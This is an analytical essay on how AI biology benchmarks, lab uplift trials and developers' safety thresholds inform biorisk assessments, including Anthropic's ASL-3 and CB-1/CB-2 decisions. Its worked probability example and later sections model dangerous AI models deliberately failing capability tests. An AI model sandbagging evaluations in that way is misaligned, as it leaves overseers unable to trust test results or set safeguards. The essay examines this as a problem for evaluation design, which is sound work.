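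The 79-fold gain is not directly comparable to the 1.4-fold estimate for novices, because the first measures a method's yield and the second measures the share of people who succeed. OpenAI also had no comparison group of scientists who tried to improve the method without GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. Luck affected the early results too, because the scientists tested each variation only once. When they retested the best candidates, many showed smaller effects.

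The experiment does show that a model's written suggestions can improve laboratory results when a competent person carries them out. A later project removed that requirement by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the system ran more than 36,000 experiments and produced a test protein for 40% less than the previous best cost. People still chose the problem and set the limits. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained internet access and analysis tools, but the team improved some of the biological materials at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to GPT-5.

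Most researchers may benefit less than these demonstrations suggest. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory (described in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

### Was the trial simply too small?

The models in the Active Site trial had some of the best scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet the trial found that they helped novices far less than most forecasters had expected from those scores. One possible explanation is that the models helped a great deal but the trial was too small to show it.

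That explains the uncertainty about the core sequence but probably not the whole gap between the written and laboratory results. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices written biology tasks and AI models from the same period, the models multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16. In the laboratory, the odds ratios for the five tasks were between 0.8 and 1.8. For cell culture, where the trial was most precise, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.5, which excludes 4.16 but overlaps with the written study's interval. The benefit was therefore probably smaller in the laboratory, and the main uncertainty is whether it was modest or absent.

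The participants may account for part of the difference. Those who answered most of the written tests came from fields such as English and film, whereas half of those in the laboratory had a background in biology and may have had less to gain from AI. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on prior laboratory experience, but their trial was too small to rule that out.

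### Did people fail to use what the models knew?

In METR's account, one of the trial's senior researchers points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. Those in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, an obvious way to ask whether a sample looked healthy. Some hardly used the models. The novices might have done better with more practice, or with tools that other companies had built on the models.

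In the trial, people who used the models more did not do statistically significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. But the interval for heavier use is wide, with an odds ratio from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The amount of use also wasn't randomly assigned. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would make heavy users look less successful even if the advice was good.

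The transcripts offer better evidence because they show what happened when people did ask. The models generally gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often gave the wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more skilful user might have noticed the mistakes or got a better answer by asking again, but a wrong answer to a reasonable question is at least partly a failure of the model.

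In November 2026 SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a reanalysis of these transcripts, which appears to be the closest work so far to a follow-up with newer models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) conclude that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

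If novices struggled with the cloning task because they got wrong advice, a trial with current models could have noticeably better results. But accurate advice helps only if novices follow it correctly, and the reanalysis didn't include a new laboratory trial.

### Do the benchmarks test the wrong thing?

The models' mistakes in cloning count against treating a high benchmark score as evidence of general laboratory competence. They did very well on expert-written troubleshooting questions but failed at choosing materials for a fairly standard task. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may suit experts better than novices, since experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts.

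In *LabBench*, a newer benchmark, AI agents must pick out the relevant facts themselves (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). The benchmark uses 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Agents receive the records up to the moment of each decision and must say what experiment to run next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next.

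When Reilly and colleagues gave the agents a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This is good evidence that models can know something without applying it at the right moment. An ordinary test question may work like such a hint, because it directs the model to the part of the problem that matters. The 41% is harder to interpret, because the criteria depend on what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice, and because Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, published the results itself.

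### Is manual skill the bottleneck?

Some of the evidence does point to manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn technique more easily by watching it. OpenAI's project compared manual skill more directly, with a robot and human scientists carrying out the same two methods for copying DNA. The improved method outperformed the standard one by similar factors, 2.1 for the robot and 2.4 for the scientists. But the robot's yields were about ten times lower, so the same instructions can evidently produce very different amounts of product.

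However, manual skill can't be the main reason for the poor results in every task. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. About four fifths learned to measure liquids accurately. Far fewer succeeded at molecular cloning, where many people went wrong when choosing their materials, before they handled any samples. AI also seems to have helped most with cell culture, the opposite of what we would expect if it could help only with planning.

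Future trials could distinguish wrong advice from poor technique by adding a third group that gets a correct written protocol from an expert. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, technique would be the obstacle, and more accurate models wouldn't help much. If it did far better while the AI group still struggled, the problem would be the models' advice or how people used it.

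Whether test scores predict success in a laboratory matters less if the person using the AI doesn't do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points to the largely untested case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. Manual skill would then no longer hold the novice back, though the design would still have to be right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise. The Active Site trial can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who is moving into a neighbouring field and needs little practice at the bench.

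Repeating the study with 2026 models would be very useful if it measured more than completions. If 7% of the AI group finished, as the forecasters predict, that would be five or six people out of 77, too few to distinguish from the four who finished in 2025. Success in cell culture, progress through the steps and the accuracy of the models' advice would be more likely to reveal a change.

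## What can such results tell a risk assessment?

A developer usually has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a laboratory trial with the new model, so it relies partly on test scores. A score can be rule-out evidence, which makes it very unlikely that the model has a dangerous capability, or rule-in evidence, which makes it very likely. Comparisons with experts tend to be good at ruling out a dangerous capability but bad at ruling one in.

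Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it would give material help to somebody trying to do harm. The developer compares the model with experts on a written test, which a model passes by beating the experts. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those pass, as do 540 of the 900 harmless ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 15% (95 in 635), while a fail lowers it to 1.4% (5 in 365).

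Passing raises the probability that a model is dangerous by half, while failing cuts it to about a seventh of its earlier value. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever nearly all dangerous models pass and many harmless ones do too.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after passing | Chance of danger after failing |
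|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Saturated | 99.8% | 98% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| One dangerous model in five fails on purpose | 76% | 60% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Half of dangerous models fail on purpose | 47.5% | 60% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

In the saturated version, a failure would still be reassuring, but fewer than 2% of models fail. Nearly every developer would see a pass, which would raise the probability only from 10% to 10.2%.

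Asking whether a model beats experts on the virology test seems no longer to distinguish recent models. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, reports that even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. Scores on the test still have room to rise. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 48.3%. Both models beat the experts, but their scores still differ.

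Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem because it makes failing the test less reassuring. The last two rows are based on the assumption that only dangerous models underperform deliberately. If more than about 37% of dangerous models did so, failing the test would be evidence that a model is dangerous.

A rule-in test must be one that harmless models rarely pass. If 40% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. Such a test is hard to replace with several easier ones. Three passes on tests like the original would raise the probability to 31% if the results were independent, but if the same models passed all three, it would stay at 15%. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated, even across different fields.

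### How developers have used the comparison

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must also apply the protections if it hasn't determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached it.

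Anthropic assessed the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but didn't apply ASL-3 protections to it. The system card for the two models therefore shows which evidence led Anthropic to treat them differently.

| Evidence | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
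| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

The comparison with virologists did almost nothing to distinguish the models. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. On the weapons questions, both models scored far below the threshold, though Anthropic distrusted the human grading. A reader who saw only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which test it was.

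The long tasks, the planning trial and the judgement of outside specialists did show a difference between the models. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned both models over three days and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some areas. They reported only some improvement in Sonnet 4, not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors. The 83% should also be read with some care, because it is the best of five attempts.

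The planning trial is the hardest to interpret. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, scoring 25% on average with basic internet resources and 63% with Opus 4. The ratio of 2.53 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, yet the company judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. That judgement is defensible because each average has a margin of error of 13 points. If both could be off by that much, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

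The upper threshold makes less sense. Anthropic's analysis put significant additional risk at a ratio of 5, and Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, so the trial could support ruling out significant additional risk but couldn't establish it by that measure.

OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it took precautions for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. In July 2025 the company treated it as "High" capability in biology without proof that it would help anyone make a weapon. In the worked example, this corresponds to acting at 10% or 15% instead of waiting for 69%.

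### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make known weapons, so it is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons and the rare expertise needed to develop them.

*CB Threat Models*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as likely crossed. Anthropic still used the virology test when it assessed the next generation for CB-1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had specialists' assessments and two trials with biologists, which are more direct evidence of whether the model helps people.

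Once one model has probably crossed a capability threshold, a developer needs less evidence to treat its successors as having crossed it too. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This takes less work than proving the capability again and errs on the side of caution, but it means the CB-1 label alone doesn't show that people have gained anything from the model.

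Whether a model beats an average virologist is almost irrelevant to CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy, describes how the company reworded the threshold in 2026. The earlier wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it matters when comparing judgements made before and after the change, because a model could speed up an expert team considerably without being able to replace its best member.

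Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, none of the assessors considered the model a world-leading expert, but Anthropic wasn't very confident in its judgement and deployed heavy biological safeguards anyway.

MCNAIR agrees with the judgement but considers the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the assessments that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also did not disclose any outside check of these risks, though it had given outsiders access to the model to examine other risks.

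MCNAIR also suggests that one automated test, a biology design task, probably underestimated the model. People had two or three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the wages MCNAIR quotes, while the model had a million tokens, which cost $50. More tokens might have raised the model's score, which matters because the test was meant to rule out a dangerous ability.

### Do the tests measure the risk?

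Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that popular fears about AI and biological weapons had little scientific support. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One, with a few small groups of students, suggested that the danger was serious but had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three studies had such a group. The RAND Corporation, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to judge its significance.

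Later evidence has weakened Peppin and colleagues' empirical conclusion. They reviewed models from 2023 and 2024, but in the 2025 planning trial participants scored two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as without it. The lack of statistical significance in small studies was also only weak evidence of safety. Their observation that one company, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the studies still applies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024, then graded Anthropic's planning trial and supplied the specialists who questioned the models. Much of this evidence therefore reflects the judgement of one group.

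Their main argument is that risk assessments should examine the whole chain of steps in an attack, because an attacker needs materials, skills and facilities as well as information. If a shortage of materials stops nearly everyone, better answers about biology won't change the risk much. This argument doesn't depend on which models the studies tested.

Ho and Berg share some of these doubts. They regard the virology test as more informative than LAB-Bench, whose protocol questions ask models to find artificial errors in published instructions. A real attacker could read the correct version. They also object that developers reveal too little about their other tests and have an incentive to test lightly. Running fewer tests gives a developer fewer chances to find something worrying. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini,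 and knew of none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Even so, Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in protecting Opus 4. This is consistent with their view that the evidence of danger was weak, because evidence can be too weak to show that a model is dangerous and still leave enough doubt to justify precautions.

SecureBio replies to critics by ranking the kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments are cheapest but persuade few sceptics. Laboratory trials are the best evidence short of an actual attack, but they cost millions of dollars and take too long to repeat for every model. Tests fall between the two, like laboratory studies of a drug before trials in patients. SecureBio accepts most of the criticisms, including that researchers don't understand well how scores relate to harm. It argues that people who dismiss tests altogether are demanding evidence that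 nobody could produce as fast as companies release models.

The reply is a convincing defence of running tests, but it doesn't make any particular test informative. Repeating a comparison in which every model outscores the experts takes little effort, but it adds almost no information to a risk assessment.

### What trials cost, and what they could add

The argument that benchmarks cost less than trials is also weaker than it looks. METR reports that the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit from AI on its main outcome, cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a trial can cost less than a benchmark. SecureBio's range for building a benchmark, tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, fits the virology test but not LAB-Bench.

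A benchmark is much cheaper to run again on the next model. But METR argues that much of its value came from showing that models were worse than experts, and models now pass most benchmarks within months.

Time and staff are bigger obstacles than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, about every six months. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks predict anything useful.

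This plan accepts that a model may be in use for months before a trial reveals a problem. METR considers that tolerable only if the chance of misuse is low and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A company can't take back a model's weights (the files needed to run it) once it has published them, so in that case the evidence has to come before release.

SecureBio suggests connecting trials and benchmarks through "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that predicts how well a vaccine works. Researchers would record how people used a model during a trial and identify where its advice failed them. They would then find or write a benchmark that tests the same kind of advice. If differences between models on the benchmark matched differences in how much the models helped people, the benchmark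 could stand in for a trial.

Suppose apprentice potters succeed 20% of the time with model A and 35% with model B, and the models score 40% and 70% on questions about kiln temperatures. If the relationship is a straight line, a new model that scores 85% should raise the apprentices' success rate to about 43%. But with only two models, any benchmark on which B scored higher would fit equally well, and newer models score higher on almost every benchmark. Researchers would need trials of several models, preferably including some whose rankings differ between benchmarks.

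SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the Active Site conversations is a start, because it identified mistakes that newer models no longer make. Establishing a correlate would also require a new trial to show whether people succeed more often with those models. Adding another model to a trial would require more participants, although METR says it is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. Dividing the 153 people in the Active Site trial among three groups instead of two would leave 51 in each, and that trial was already too small to measure completions well.

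Even a good correlate could stop working once companies use it to make decisions. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability kept growing.

### What a score leaves out

A rough formula shows how little of the risk a test score covers. For one group of potential attackers, the extra number of successful attacks is

N × q × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s).

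N is the number of people who would try, and q is the share who can get the materials and facilities. The chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and s is the share of the model's contribution that safeguards prevent. A model's test score is indirect evidence about p₁ and no evidence about the other terms.

The size of each group matters as much as how much the model helps it. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 100 half-trained apprentices attempt a difficult glaze. A model raises the beginners' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and the apprentices' from 10% to 20%. The apprentices' success rate only doubles while the beginners' rises fivefold, but the model adds ten successful pots among the apprentices and four among the beginners.

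SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, so trials with complete novices may miss the greater danger. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's uplift limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those with existing expertise.

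The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that a later Anthropic threat report describes scientific researchers misusing its models in this way. If so, trained people are already a concern. But their use of a model doesn't show that they needed it, and SecureBio expects that need to be hard to prove even after an attack.

A small chance of success can also matter when a model has many users. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If a model enabled 1% of ten million other people to reach that level, the total would rise to 130,000. A trial with 77 people using the model would probably record at most one success. Most of those 130,000 people would not want to harm anyone, and no test of the model can show how many would.

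Forecasters seem to take these other factors seriously. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A tenfold increase in success, from 5% to 50%, therefore corresponded to roughly a fourfold increase in estimated risk. The three estimates lie close to a straight line, which implies a risk of about 0.2% even if no novice succeeded, perhaps because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people.

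Safeguards can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 didn't cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. A risk assessment therefore has to check whether safeguards are running, as well as whether the model is capable enough to need them.

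### False alarms and missed dangers

Restricting a harmless model is a false alarm, which costs the developer money and may block biologists' legitimate questions. A missed danger could lead to many deaths. SecureBio considers the missed danger far worse, and the worked example shows how much this difference in harm matters.

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and a missed danger is k times as costly as a false alarm, adding safeguards is the better choice when

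k > (1 − p)/p.

Before the test, p is 10%, so the developer should add safeguards if k is more than 9. After a pass, it should add them if k is more than 5.7, and after a failure only if k is more than 72. (This assumes that safeguards work perfectly. Weaker ones would need a larger k.)

Somebody who thinks a missed danger is 30 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore add safeguards by default and remove them only if the model fails the test. If the model beats the experts, this person's decision stays the same, since the safeguards were already justified. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad, even a failure isn't reassuring enough to remove the safeguards, so the test has no effect on the decision. A pass changes the decision only when a missed danger is between 5.7 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and on the saturated version of the test that range shrinks to between 8.8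 and 9.

Anthropic's rule for ASL-3 follows the same logic, since it requires protection unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the threshold. The decision to remove safeguards therefore depends entirely on evidence that the model is weak. If one dangerous model in five fails on purpose, a failed test justifies removing safeguards only when k is at most 15, compared with 72 when every model tries its best.

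Developers can reduce the harm that false alarms cause. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because early use gives companies time to reduce the number of scientific questions that models wrongly refuse. When false alarms do less harm, precaution is easier to justify on weak evidence. Better evidence is still needed, since restrictions that add only a small burden per question can still add up across many researchers.

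### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can check this reasoning only if developers publish it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the reporting standard whose rules for human baselines came up earlier, to encourage such disclosure. They compare it to the reporting guidelines that medical journals use for clinical trials. Meeting all 28 of STREAM's criteria wouldn't show that a model is safe.

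For each test, the company should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence for it, and means that further testing is needed. If a test isn't central to the safety assessment, the company has to say so.

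Five further criteria cover how the results led to a decision. The company should

- state its conclusion about the risk, and how much each piece of evidence contributed to it;
- describe the results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether it had registered them in advance;
- predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or one to two years if it will publish the weights;
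- report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release;
- describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

The requirement to describe what would have changed the conclusion is especially useful for comparisons with experts. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic published a threshold for nearly every test, which is more than most companies did at the time. But Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial wasn't low enough to rule out ASL-3, even though it was below the stated limit of 2.8. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 was low enough. Readers can't tell where between those two ratios the decision would have changed.

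Readers also can't tell whether any score on the virology test would have affected Anthropic's decision. If a model scored below 22.1% after its predecessors had scored above it, a testing fault or deliberate underperformance would be a more likely explanation than a loss of knowledge. If Anthropic would have ignored such a score, the comparison with experts played no part in the decision, and Anthropic could have said so in one sentence of the card.
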